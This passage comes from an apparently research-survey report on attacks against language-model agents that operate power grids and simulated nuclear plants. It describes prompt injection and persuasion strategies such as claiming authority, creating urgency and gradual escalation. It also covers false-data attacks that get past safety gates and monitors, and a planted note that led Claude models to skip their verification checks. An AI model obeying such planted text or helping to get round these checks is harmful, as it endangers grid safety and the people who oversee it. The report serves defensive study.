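The attacks described so far change numbers or cut lines. A learned controller receives a fixed list of measurements, which software can check against the laws of circuits. A language-model operator also reads shift reports, work orders, supplier notices and messages from colleagues. Text has no counterpart to bad-data detection because no equation relates a genuine work order to the rest of the grid's data, so a false one only has to be plausible.

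*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on language-model agents (models that can call other programs), distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker writes to the model, while in indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in a document, record or tool result that the model will read later. Either can change which tool the agent calls, what values it passes to the tool and how it interprets the result. On a grid, an agent might simulate the loss of the wrong line and then accurately report that the simulation showed no overload.

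Some designs split the work among several agents. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), a research system for fixing overloads and voltage problems on standard test networks, one agent plans a set of actions and another tests them in simulation before they take effect. The second agent may catch the first one's mistakes, but it also gives an attacker another agent to mislead. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents, includes attacks in which one compromised agent misleads the rest. It notes that an agent that produces nonsense is easier to detect than a persuasive one.

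### A simulated control room under attack

The most detailed public test of a team of language-model operators comes from nuclear power. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated nuclear plant and had another language model send them misleading messages. The researchers work at AIM Intelligence, a Korean AI company, and KAERI, South Korea's atomic energy research institute.

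In each run, the same model fills all five roles at the plant. A senior operator has the final say, two operators handle the reactor and turbine sides, a field operator does minor jobs, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. The plant is a simple program that tracks 14 quantities, such as coolant pressure and temperature, and uses them to work out the condition of six critical safety functions, including controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core. Each function is intact, degraded or lost, and an attack succeeds only if the plant loses one. This is a real advantage over most tests of this kind because nobody has to judge whether a model's reply sounds dangerous.

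The attacker could send up to ten messages in a session. It could pose as an outside organization, a manager, a maintenance worker, or a supplier. It could also speak through a compromised software assistant that the operators consult. After each message, it received a short summary of what had happened and could adjust the next one. Its strategies were claiming authority, creating urgency, building trust gradually, and extracting the operators' hidden instructions. It could not log in to the controls or alter measurements.

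In every run, a fixed rule graded each action by its type, the equipment involved and the state of the plant, and blocked some actions outright, such as disabling a safety system. Serious actions also needed approval from a simple program that stood in for a human supervisor. If these rules worked as designed, the plant lost its safety functions either through actions the rules allowed or because the team failed to act when it should have.

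### The same 149 attacks against four models

To compare models fairly, Lee and colleagues recorded attack sessions and replayed 149 of them, word for word, against four models.

| Model | Sessions in which the plant lost a safety function | Sessions that defeated only this model | Strategy that worked best against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 | Claiming authority (16.1%) |
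| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 | Claiming authority (22.6%) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 | Creating urgency (16.7%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 | Creating urgency (16.7%) |

The overall rates differ too little to rank the models. With 149 sessions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 14% for the best result and from about 8% to 18% for the worst.

Lee and colleagues put more weight on how little the failures overlapped. In fifty sessions, at least one model failed, but all four never failed in the same session. They infer that the models have different weaknesses and that letting any one of the four veto an action would have stopped every attack in the set.

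The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose the models failed independently, each at its own rate. The chance that one session defeats all four would be 0.114 × 0.087 × 0.121 × 0.114, or about 0.00014, so the expected number among 149 sessions is 0.02. The expected number that defeat at least one model is

149 × (1 − 0.886 × 0.913 × 0.879 × 0.886) ≈ 55

The experiment found 50, so the failures overlapped slightly more than chance would predict. Four models that each fail about a tenth of the time will rarely all fail together, even if they have very similar weaknesses and luck decides which sessions succeed.

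Lee and colleagues ran each model once. Running one model several times on the same sessions would help to settle whether different models protect the plant better than copies of one model. If Gemma lost a different 18 sessions on the second attempt, four copies of Gemma might protect the plant about as well as four different models. Some results weakly suggest real differences between models. Attempts to suppress one alarm defeated Gemma in 7 of 18 sessions and GPT-5.4 mini in only 1, but these are small numbers picked from many comparisons.

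Lee and colleagues call the panel result an upper bound because a real panel would add delay and an attacker could learn to target its weakest member. A veto can also do harm by itself, since one member's doubt could block a drastic action that the plant needs quickly in an emergency.

### Why fresh attacks succeeded more often

In a larger experiment on two of the models, the attacker wrote new messages for each model instead of replaying old ones. Over about 574 sessions per model, the plant lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates were twice the replay rate for GPT and more than four times that for Claude.

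Part of the reason is presumably that the attacker could adapt each message to the team's previous response. A replayed message was written in reply to a different team, and may refer to a request that the new team has already refused.

Lee and colleagues' selection of replay sessions probably also lowered the rate. They drew the 149 sessions from 217 that met their quality rules, out of an initial 574. One rule dropped sessions with fewer than three attacker messages. But a session ends as soon as the plant loses a safety function, and almost all successful attacks succeeded within the first three messages, so the rule removed attacks that had worked on the first or second message. Those may well have been the most effective.

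The order of the two models also reversed. Claude did worse than GPT in the larger experiment, by a margin too wide to be explained by chance in the sampling of sessions, but had the lowest failure rate in the replay. Replay compares models on equal terms, but a real attacker would read the replies and adjust. The higher rates are therefore more relevant to deciding whether to let a model run equipment, though even they come from one attacking model with a limit of ten messages.

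Claiming authority was the most effective strategy in the larger experiment, with success rates of 37.8% against GPT and 54.2% against Claude. Gradual escalation came next, at 29.2% and 50.3%. Attempts to extract hidden instructions led to the loss of a safety function in only about a tenth of sessions. Among the specific goals Lee and colleagues compare, the models differed most on messages that appeared to come from the plant's manager, which succeeded in 24.2% of sessions with GPT and 50.0% with Claude.

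### Why the safeguards helped one model and not the other

The larger experiment also tested ten optional safeguards, including checking the origin of incoming messages, requiring two operators to agree on serious actions, requiring the team to cite a written procedure, and locking certain alarms so that nobody could silence them. Lee and colleagues ran the plant with all ten on or all ten off, with and without the safety adviser, in normal operation and during a small coolant leak. The table gives the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function, with about 72 sessions behind each figure.

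| Plant condition | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4 mini: safeguards off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5: safeguards off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Present | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal operation | Absent | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Present | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Absent | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

With the safeguards, GPT's overall failure rate fell from 27.1% to 20.2%, and Claude's rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. Claude's increase is well within chance, so the safeguards made no clear difference to its safety. Its rise in normal operation with the adviser present was larger, at 10 percentage points, but that is seven extra failures in 72 sessions and could also be chance. GPT's fall from 13 failures to 1 in the same conditions is much less likely to be chance.

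The safeguards gave GPT a net benefit only when the adviser was present. Without it, they cut GPT's failures by 5.6 points in normal operation but added 5.6 points during the leak. The adviser is itself a language model, and if it is the same model as the operator, it may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch. In the logs, Lee and colleagues found that the Claude adviser had approved many requests based on false authority that the GPT adviser rejected.

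They also suggest that the safeguards depend on how a model writes. Most of the ten act on recognisable items, such as a formal request for action or a reference to a procedure. Claude apparently put more of its harmful responses in ordinary prose, which the safeguards didn't detect. The researchers consider this explanation plausible but did not test it. If it is right, a utility could weaken its safeguards without changing them, by switching models or accepting a supplier's update that changes how the model phrases things.

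Some of the gap between the two models in the table may come from differences in the attacks, which Lee and colleagues describe as identical in one place and as newly written for each model in another. The replay could have tested this, but the selection rules left it with no sessions that combined normal operation, adviser and full safeguards, where the contrast is sharpest.

Averaged over the four set-ups, GPT's failure rate was about 17% in normal operation and 31% during the coolant leak, while Claude's hardly changed. Operators can lose a safety function by handling a leak badly, even without an attack. Lee and colleagues attribute each loss to a particular message, but they give no failure rate for leaks without an attacker, so it is unclear how many of the losses during the leak were caused by the messages.

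### What carries over to a grid

Like the simulated plant, a utility's control room receives notices from suppliers, requests from managers, and work orders from maintenance crews, so attacks that use false authority or false urgency should work there in much the same way. The failure rates don't apply to a grid, though. The plant is an abstract program, and Lee and colleagues say their results concern how teams of agents cope with attackers, not reactor physics. On a grid, relays would still trip overloaded lines regardless of what the operators had been told, and harm would mean overloads or disconnected customers instead of a lost safety function.

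The models were also small and are no longer current. Haiku 5.5 had succeeded Haiku 4.5 by November 2026. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models falsified data from a simulated local network and a planted note saying that checks were unnecessary. They approved 3 of 87 unsafe requests. That is much better than the nuclear results, but one fixed note is a far weaker attack than ten messages from an attacker who reads the replies. Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack of that kind on a team of current models running a grid.

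Mylonas and colleagues tested hostile text on a prototype assistant for the Greek transmission grid, but with a narrower measure of success. They checked whether the surrounding software enforced its rules, such as running only approved tools and waiting for the operator's permission. They ran 118 tasks three times with each of four models, and the software enforced its rules in all 1,416 runs. From this, they calculate that the rules hold at least 99.8% of the time.

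However, only 14 of the 118 tasks were attacks, and they accounted for 168 runs. By the calculation used earlier for clean records, no failures in 168 runs is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 1.8%. That upper limit should be higher, because the three repeats of each task are not independent attacks. Most of the twelve families of attack had only one example, and none of the attacks adapted to the assistant's replies.

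The actions that needed permission were also mild. The model could simulate a line outage or start two kinds of forecast, so the 45 unauthorised runs after the researchers removed the checking software would not have moved any equipment. The experiment shows that ordinary software can reliably enforce a rule about which tools a model may use. That may not be enough, because in the nuclear-plant tests the plant came to harm even though the fixed rules were in force throughout.

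### Unsafe proposals with nobody attacking

Language models also make dangerous suggestions when no one is attacking them, so a test of attacks needs a baseline. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) measured how often this happens on simulated local distribution networks. In the simulations, a fault has cut off some customers and protective equipment has isolated the damaged section. The model must choose which switches to operate to restore supply. It can ask for sensor readings, customers' reports and the state of fault indicators, send a crew to inspect a location, or test a switch before using it.

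The researchers built 800 cases, each in five versions that differ in the quality of the information the model receives. In the best version, the model gets correct data from every part of the network. In the worst, only a quarter of the network has sensors, and 30% of the fault indicators are wrong. The fault and the network stay the same within each case, so any change in the model's performance comes from the information it receives.

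Before any switch closed to reconnect customers, a safety gate simulated the result and blocked the action if, for example, a line would overload or the fault would become live again. The five models each made between 0.16 and 0.21 unsafe proposals per episode, or roughly one every five or six restoration attempts. Across all 78,750 episodes in the study, the gate blocked 15,706 actions, and no unsafe action went ahead. When the researchers simulated the blocked actions, 96.4% would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment, so few of the blocks were unnecessary.

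These proposal rates average the clean data with the four degraded versions, so they don't show how much bad data increased unsafe proposals. The quality of the restoration plans provides indirect evidence. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary score each plan from 0 (as good as the best plan they found) to 1 (no better than doing nothing). From the clean data to the worst data, the average score rose from 0.065 to 0.158 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.060 to 0.089 for Qwen 2.5 7B, the best model. But telling the models the true state of the network changed their scores by no more than 0.045 and made two of them slightly worse. Poor data apparently explain only some of the mistakes, and the rest come from the models' own decisions.

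The averages also hide the worst cases. At least half of each model's episodes matched the best plan, but the worst twentieth came close to leaving customers without power for the full four hours. With noisy data, an idealised version of conventional restoration software scored 0.054, and the best language model scored 0.089. The language models tested are small and fairly old, and the largest has 24 billion parameters. Stronger ones would probably do better.

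The restoration study's rate of one unsafe proposal every five or six episodes counts suggestions that a gate blocked, while the nuclear failure rates count harm that got past the safeguards. Comparing them therefore can't show that attacks add little. The restoration results still matter for investigators, because if a model often proposes unsafe switching when nobody is attacking it, one unsafe proposal is poor evidence of an attack.

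They also show how much depends on the gate. An attacker who could disable it could wait for these models to make a harmful mistake, without having to mislead them. The gate in this study used the true state of the simulated network, which no real gate has access to. A real gate has to rely on measurements and records, as in *TwinGridShield* (2026), which tests a language model's proposed actions on a network twin, or on extra evidence of the kind Xia proposes.

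### Government testbeds without published results

The United States government has built two facilities for tests like these. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced one of them, Mjölnir, in April. CESER is the department's office for energy security and emergency response. A utility or supplier uploads a model for forecasting, planning or grid management and runs attacks against it. The testbed measures how likely the model is to behave wrongly or unsafely or to reveal confidential data, and how it performs when something around it fails or an attacker compromises it. Because the tests are comparable across models, a buyer could see how much more robust one product is than another. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* lists grid operators, suppliers and research organisations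 among the intended users.

In July, the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. It offers two kinds of experiment. "Configuration transfer" changes one part of the system at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the simulated environment, and measures the effect. "Limit discovery" makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Users can also examine the separate question of how well a model would serve an attacker. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports new research on that question.

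The published experiments give reason to change one part at a time. In the nuclear test, the same safeguards had different effects on two models. In the restoration test, where a higher score is worse, reducing the instructions to a bare description of the permitted commands raised the smallest Qwen model's score by 0.668, most of the way to that of a useless model, but slightly improved Llama's. A robustness score for a model on its own would not show either effect. A utility would need to test the model with the instructions, tools and safeguards it intends to use, and test again when any of them changes.

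Neither announcement includes a test result, and no results from either testbed appear to be public. Companies that upload their models may not want the models' weaknesses known, and a detailed report could help attackers. But without published results, outsiders can't tell how many models the laboratory has tested, how many failed, or whether any utility has changed its plans because of the tests.

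Other national laboratories are at a similar or earlier stage. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, describes an Idaho National Laboratory programme that plans to test grid AI on a full-scale test grid at up to 138 kilovolts, but gives no results. Tests on real equipment at that voltage would show things that a text-based plant cannot, such as whether a relay acts before a bad command does damage. At the programme's first workshop, many suppliers eager to sell AI tools acknowledged that they had no systematic way to assess the risks.

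*Security of artificial intelligence*, from NLR (formerly NREL), describes a joint project on AI that detects and counters attacks on distributed energy resources, including a testbed with real hardware. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* covers work on detection and response tools and emulated testbeds. Sandia's work and NLR's testbed are part of the AI-FORTS programme. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the programme into defending against AI, defending with AI and securing the AI itself. Only the last concerns attacks on AI that helps run a grid, and much of the published description is about using AI for defence.

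No utility appears to have published a red-team test of a language-model operator. Large industry exercises haven't provided one either. GridEx, the biggest security exercise for North America's electricity industry, takes place every two years, and more than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Two summaries of that exercise and its findings don't mention AI. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario involving a sporting event, drones and military threats, and the American Public Power Association says the lessons-learned report that followed in March 2026 covers responses to cyber and physical attacks.

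Simulations do not test how people respond to an assistant's advice. In the nuclear experiment, a few lines of code stood in for the human supervisor. GridEx already puts real staff under pressure with incomplete information, so its organisers could give some of them an assistant with a planted message in its input and record how often they follow its advice.

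## Safety checks that rely on the same data as the AI

Most designs for letting a language model act on a grid put a safety gate between the model and the equipment. In the design described by Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, the language model interprets the request and chooses which programs to run, a conventional program does the calculation, and a gate checks the result against physical and operating limits. The gate releases an action only if a network twin predicts that the grid will stay within those limits.

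A gate of this kind can block a harmful command whether the cause was a planted instruction, a flaw in a learned controller or an ordinary mistake. But its prediction relies on a state estimate and network records, usually the same ones the AI used. If they are wrong, the AI may propose something harmful and the gate may approve it for the same reason. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of this shared-data failure in AI control generally, for example when a safety filter uses the same corrupted camera feed or map as the planner it checks.

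### A gate with an exact model and with a wrong one

*TwinGridShield*, a prototype from August 2026, accepts only four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers, or do nothing. It first checks that the command is well formed, then calculates the resulting power flows on a twin of a 14-bus grid, using the linear model described earlier. It blocks any command that would split the network, overload a line, push a generator past its limits or disconnect too many customers. A person then receives the blocked command and a list of the limits it would break. The check nearly always took less than half a millisecond.

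The test used a random program in place of a language model, set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time under attack and 6% of the time otherwise. In 500 attacked trials, it made 421 unsafe proposals. The experimenter chose the attack rate, so it does not measure how easily prompt injection misleads any real model. The test does show how the safeguards handled the same proposals. A check on command format let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through, and the gate let none through.

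The test was almost certain to produce that zero because the same twin, with the same line ratings and picture of the grid, decided both which actions counted as unsafe and which to block. The result confirms that the software follows its own rule. A second experiment is more informative because the gate kept its original model while the simulated grid differed from it. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the gate accepted.

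| Size of error | Demand at each bus wrong by up to this much | Every line can carry this much less than the model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand did less harm than errors in line ratings because they were random and partly cancelled out, while the rating errors were all in the same direction. If the records give a line's limit as 100 megawatts and the real limit is 80, the gate will approve any action that loads the line to between 80 and 100. The exact percentages depend on the ratings, which the experimenter invented because the standard 14-bus grid has no suitable ones.

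Random errors are also a mild test, because an attacker would choose errors that don't cancel out. The 5.63% figure therefore doesn't show how well the gate would work against false data injection.

The governance software that Mylonas and colleagues built for the Greek grid prototype can't ensure that the measurements it relies on are true. Their tests with corrupted measurements used invalid values and implausible outliers, which software can flag, but carefully matched false readings would look normal.

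### False data that misleads the AI and the gate together

Xia tested gates against attacker-chosen false data and compared their decisions with a simulated grid that the gates had no access to. The decisions were about solar power on a local distribution network. Operators sometimes cap solar output because it raises the voltage nearby. Each test case involves requests to raise output at two to five capped solar plants, and the gate has to check whether any voltage would then exceed 1.05 times its normal value.

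The network has 123 buses and 26 solar installations with a combined capacity of 8.13 megawatts. Xia used two models of it. The first represented the real grid and was used to determine whether a request was actually unsafe. The second was the operator's digital twin, built from records and fed with measurements. Most of those measurements came from the solar plants through the cloud services of manufacturers or aggregators. The utility had only a few sensors of its own, and its forecasts of customers' demand were typically off by 30%.

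The attacker controls the readings from all 26 solar plants and knows the operator's model and measurements, but can't alter the utility's sensors or smart meters. This is a strong attacker. Flaws in manufacturers' cloud services make such access plausible, but the plants on a real network may well use several services, and the attacker would have to break into each one.

The solar plants' power readings have a typical leverage of about 0.99, so an attacker can move the state estimate almost freely. In the typical case, the largest change to any reported solar voltage was about 0.5%. The bad-data detection score rose by 0.9, but triggering the alarm would have required a rise of about 30.

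Without an attack, a gate that combined the twin with bad-data detection approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Under attack, it approved 95% of unsafe requests. A weaker attacker, who controlled only the readings from the plants making the request, got 39% of unsafe requests past it.

As with other attacks on the state estimate, this failure doesn't depend on AI. Xia tested every gate with the same requests, regardless of who had proposed them.

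### Checking against an independent meter

Xia's alternative, evidence-independent verification, uses smart meter readings, which reach the utility by a route the attacker doesn't control. As a hypothetical example, suppose false data lower the estimated voltage at one point to 1.035, and the twin predicts that the request will raise it by 0.012. The ordinary gate adds the two, gets 1.047 and approves the request. The new gate instead adds the predicted rise to the smart meter reading at the same point, which is 1.042. The result is 1.054, which is above the limit, so it rejects the request.

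The gate does this at the four meters where the twin predicts the largest rise. If all four results are within the limit, it releases a half or a quarter of the requested power as a trial and checks that voltages change as predicted. Under the same attack, this gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests.

Several simpler remedies did much worse. The table gives results for the main ones, including a test with wrong records that involves no attacker.

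| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase label | Safe requests rejected, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin with bad-data detection | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Asks the solar plants for their readings again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Compares four smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
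| Recalculates the result from four smart meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Same, plus a trial release | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Querying the solar plants again fails because the attacker repeats the false answer. A safety margin also fails against an attacker who knows it and aims just inside it.

Comparing the smart meters with the estimate did badly, even though that gate also had independent readings, because a gap small enough to pass as meter error can still carry the voltage over the limit. In the example, the meter and the estimate differ by 0.007, which is enough to do so. Xia's simulated meters have typical errors of about 0.3%, so the gap is only a little over two standard deviations. With four meters to check, a test that rarely gives false alarms can't flag a gap of that size. Recalculating the result works better because it tests only whether the limit would be broken, not whether the estimate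 looks wrong.

Feeding the meter readings into the state estimator was also a weak defence. Xia set the direct check and the estimator to reject about 10% of safe requests in a first set of cases, then compared them on new ones. The direct check approved 8.4% of unsafe requests, and the estimator approved 31.9%. The estimator combined the four meter readings with false solar readings of similar nominal accuracy, so the meter readings typically corrected only 16% of the error. In the example, that would raise the estimate from 1.035 to about 1.036. The predicted result would be 1.048, so the gate would still approve the request.

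The estimator came close to the direct check, at 10.4%, when Xia set it to give all the solar readings very little weight. To do this, a utility would have to decide in advance which source to distrust. When the attacker controlled only a few plants' readings, the reweighted estimator did better than the direct check, because it could use the other plants' true readings.

### Does a second model help as much as a second source?

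Another way to check an AI is to ask a different AI. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, compared using a different model for the second check with using an independent data source. They tested computer administration tasks, such as restarting a failed job or changing who has access to a system, and two checks had to agree before an action went ahead. When the same small model checked the same data twice, it approved 74.2% of unsafe proposals. Changing only the model for the second check lowered this to 62.9%, changing only the data source lowered it to 33.3%, and changing both lowered it to 22.9%.

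The four-model veto was suggested after the nuclear-plant experiment, in which the plant's own readings stayed accurate. If the readings were false, four models using them might well agree on the wrong answer.

The benefit of a second source has limits. When every source was out of date, two different models using different sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals. In a separate test on financial tables, the benefit disappeared. Only one checker approved any answers, and it approved 17% of the unsafe ones when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that better evidence helps only if the checker can understand it. This requirement matters less for Xia's gate, which only adds two numbers and compares the sum with a limit.

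*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a theoretical paper on mobile networks, proves that a monitor can lose its safety guarantee when an attacker controls enough of its inputs, and that a few trusted measurements can restore the guarantee.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with other US agencies and partners in six other countries, recommends training staff to check an AI's output against alternative sensors, including voltage readings. Xia's results suggest that the route a reading takes matters more than having a second reading, and that a human operator who looks only at the falsified estimate is no more independent than the gate.

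A utility would have to trace the routes its readings take itself. Smart meters and solar plants may seem separate but share a communications network, as the wind farm and the smaller heat and power plant did in Poland. An attacker inside such a network might be able to reach both sets of readings.

### Rejected requests and a deliberately hard test

The protection also blocks more safe requests. With correct data, Xia's full gate rejected 22% of them, compared with 3% for the ordinary gate. If nobody is attacking and the estimate of 1.035 is right, but the smart meter reads 0.004 too high, the gate adds 0.012 to 1.039, gets 1.051 and rejects a safe request. Each extra meter is another chance for this to happen. Going from one meter to 16 cut the share of unsafe requests approved under attack from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests rejected from 11% to 37%.

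These figures come from requests that Xia deliberately placed close to the limit. Safe requests would have taken the highest voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495, and unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065. In that range, a small error can change whether a request appears safe. The check on the four meters rejected 56% of the safe requests that came within 0.25% of the limit, but only about 1% of those that stayed at least 0.75% below it. Most requests on an ordinary day would be even further from the limit, so the gate should reject far fewer of them.

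The same choice makes the attack look easier. To hide a result of 1.06, an attacker has to lower the estimate by only about 1%. Hiding a much larger violation would take larger changes to the data, which bad-data detection is more likely to catch. The high success rate is still relevant to an attacker who can wait for a day when voltages are close to the limit. The consequences here are also modest, since a voltage of 1.065 can strain equipment and may cause some inverters to disconnect but is much less serious than a blackout.

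Xia tested 1,654 requests across many conditions. The 95% figure (95% confidence interval 90% to 97%) and the 3.1% figure (1.3% to 7.3%) are both based on 147 unsafe requests. The gap between the gates is far too large to be due to chance. The 22% rejection rate is based on 148 safe requests. All of these results come from one simulated network, and the troublesome voltages all occurred in the same part of it.

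Smart meters can take minutes to return a reading, so this check can't protect a controller that acts within seconds. Even for slower decisions, conditions could change between the reading and the action, for instance if clouds clear and solar output rises. Xia's simulations held conditions constant, so they didn't test this. Zheng and colleagues tested an equivalent problem on a live database. In 36 runs, another program changed the data after the last check, and every gate that relied only on earlier checks let the same 12 unsafe actions through.

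To save time, Xia suggests using the meters only when the predicted voltage is close to the limit. This shortcut is weak because the attacker falsifies the prediction. For 22% of the unsafe requests, the attacker could push the predicted voltage below 1.04 without setting off bad-data detection, which is how those requests got past the gate with a 1% margin. A utility that consulted the meters only for predictions above 1.04 would never check those requests.

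### Attacks designed for the new gate

The attacks so far targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then gave the attacker full knowledge of each gate and its settings, including which meters it would read, but not what the readings would be. The attacker could choose the best of 18 candidate attacks for each request.

One of them nearly defeated the independent check. The meter supplies the present voltage, but the gate relies on the twin to predict the voltage rise, and the twin used the solar plants' reported output to calculate it. Suppose a plant with a capacity of 100 kilowatts is producing 20 and requests 70 more, and the attacker makes it report 60. The twin adds 70 to 60, caps the total at 100, and predicts that output will rise by only 40. This lowers the predicted voltage rise from 0.012 to about 0.007. With the meter's true reading of 1.042, the gate calculates a voltage of 1.049 and approves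 the request, although the real result will be 1.054. The trial release doesn't expose the false report either, because it adds only half the request, 35 kilowatts, which brings the reported output to 95, still within the plant's capacity.

When attackers could use this kind of attack, Xia's gate approved 87% of unsafe requests in a new set of 143. The remedy was to calculate the rise from the operator's output caps, which the attacker can't change, instead of from the plants' reports. After that change, the best attacks got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 11% for attacks aimed at the ordinary gate. The 11% is higher than the earlier 3.1%, apparently because these tests used a looser setting that rejects fewer safe requests. The gate that fed meter readings into the estimator approved 78% under attacks designed for it.

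The attacks that remained mostly hid small violations. Among the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, they got only 1.7% past the independent check. But the 20% figure warrants caution. Xia had designed the gate specifically to avoid corruptible data and still overlooked one route, and someone who searched beyond the 18 candidates might find another. Xia also predicted that at least 90% of the remaining attacks would shift the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% did.

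### Wrong records with nobody attacking

A safety check can also rely on the same mistaken records as the AI. Local power lines usually have three live conductors, called phases, and most homes and small solar systems connect to just one. Utilities' records of which one are often wrong. *Unbalanced Multi-Phase Distribution Grid Topology Estimation and Bus Phase Identification* (2018) reports that up to 10% of phase labels are wrong or unknown on some networks. *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method* (2022) shows how much the share varies. Its method flagged 38 labels as wrong on one real line with 450 meters, of which 37 were confirmed, and flagged none on another with 73 meters.

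Xia gave one solar plant in each test case a wrong phase label. The ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. This rate applies only when a plant involved in the request has such an error, so it isn't the failure rate of a whole network.

Smart meters helped less here than they did against the attacker. The twin predicts that the voltage will rise on phase A when it will rise on phase B, and the records that match each meter to a phase may be wrong in the same way. The meter readings are correct, but the gate adds the wrong rise to them. Recalculating from the meter readings lowered unsafe approvals to 28%. Adding the trial release lowered them to 12%, because it tests the prediction. If half the request should raise a meter's voltage by 0.006 and the reading rises by only 0.001, the records are probably wrong. A constant error in the meter doesn't matter, since it affects the readings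 before and after the release equally.

Most of the remaining approvals followed a trial with only a quarter of the requested power, where the difference between the predicted and actual change was often hard to tell from noise. The gate also rejected 30% of the safe requests in these cases. Xia counts those rejections as correct because the model was wrong and a person should look at it.

Other errors were easier to handle. When a line's impedance was 60% higher than the records showed, unsafe approvals fell from 24% with the ordinary gate to 10% with the full one. When an inverter's voltage control was off but recorded as on, unsafe approvals fell from 12% to 3%. Bad-data detection caught every wrong switch position, so no unsafe request got through, but the ordinary gate then rejected every safe request too, and would have continued to until someone corrected the record. Such mistakes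 also cause integration faults on real grids, and they can be indistinguishable from sabotage at the gate because a false label has the same effect whoever entered it.

### Language models that checked without being told

Xia expected language models to fail as the ordinary gate did, because their tools gave them the same false estimate. A simple program that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request under attack. But the three Claude 5.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) checked the smart meters without being told to in 89% to 100% of runs, noticed that voltages were higher than the estimate, and reduced the request, rejected it or passed it to a person. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the voltage limit.

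That total overstates the evidence, since it comes from 29 unsafe situations, each tested with two versions of the attack on three models. By the earlier rule for clean records, no failures in 174 independent trials would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2%, but no failures in 29 would put it at about 10%. The set-up may also have encouraged checking, because the meters were among only seven tools the models had and every result carried a label showing its data source. A model in a control room without access to such meters couldn't have checked at all.

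The habit was also easy to disturb. The earlier planted note, which called checks unnecessary, led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the plants that had made the request and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Xia's gate, applied afterwards to the same decisions, blocked all three approvals. CISA advises that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial control, and the fact that a single sentence can stop a model from checking is a good reason to keep the final decision outside the model.

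Writing the checking rules into the models' instructions made no clear difference. With wrong phase labels, the number of violations in 23 unsafe requests went from 4 to 1 for Haiku, from 1 to 4 for Sonnet and from 0 to 2 for Opus. These numbers are too small to show a trend. A simple program that followed the written rules exactly caused 6 violations, so the rules were part of the problem, as they were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

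The models' caution also reduced the power they released in safe cases with correct data, to between 68% and 76% of the amount requested. The simple trusting program released 96% when Xia's gate checked its decisions.

In a final experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one version, the models could choose whether to use it, and in the other, the grid carried out only actions that the tool had approved. Making the check mandatory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests for each model and version, Haiku caused 10 violations when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was mandatory, while Sonnet caused 11 and 14, respectively. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

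Requiring the tool's approval made little difference because both models already used the tool almost every time, Haiku in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Nearly all the remaining violations came from actions that the tool had wrongly approved, mostly because of wrong phase labels. By contrast, a program that never used the tool caused 72 violations when it was free to act and none when approval was mandatory, because the grid then refused everything it proposed.

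A mandatory check is only as safe as the checker, and this checker was unreliable when the trial release was small. With wrong phase labels, 44 of the 135 actions it approved after a quarter-size trial were unsafe, compared with 1 of the 119 it approved after a half-size trial. A larger trial would catch more of these errors, but it would also raise the voltage further before anyone knew the records were wrong.

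## How integration faults cause rare but severe failures

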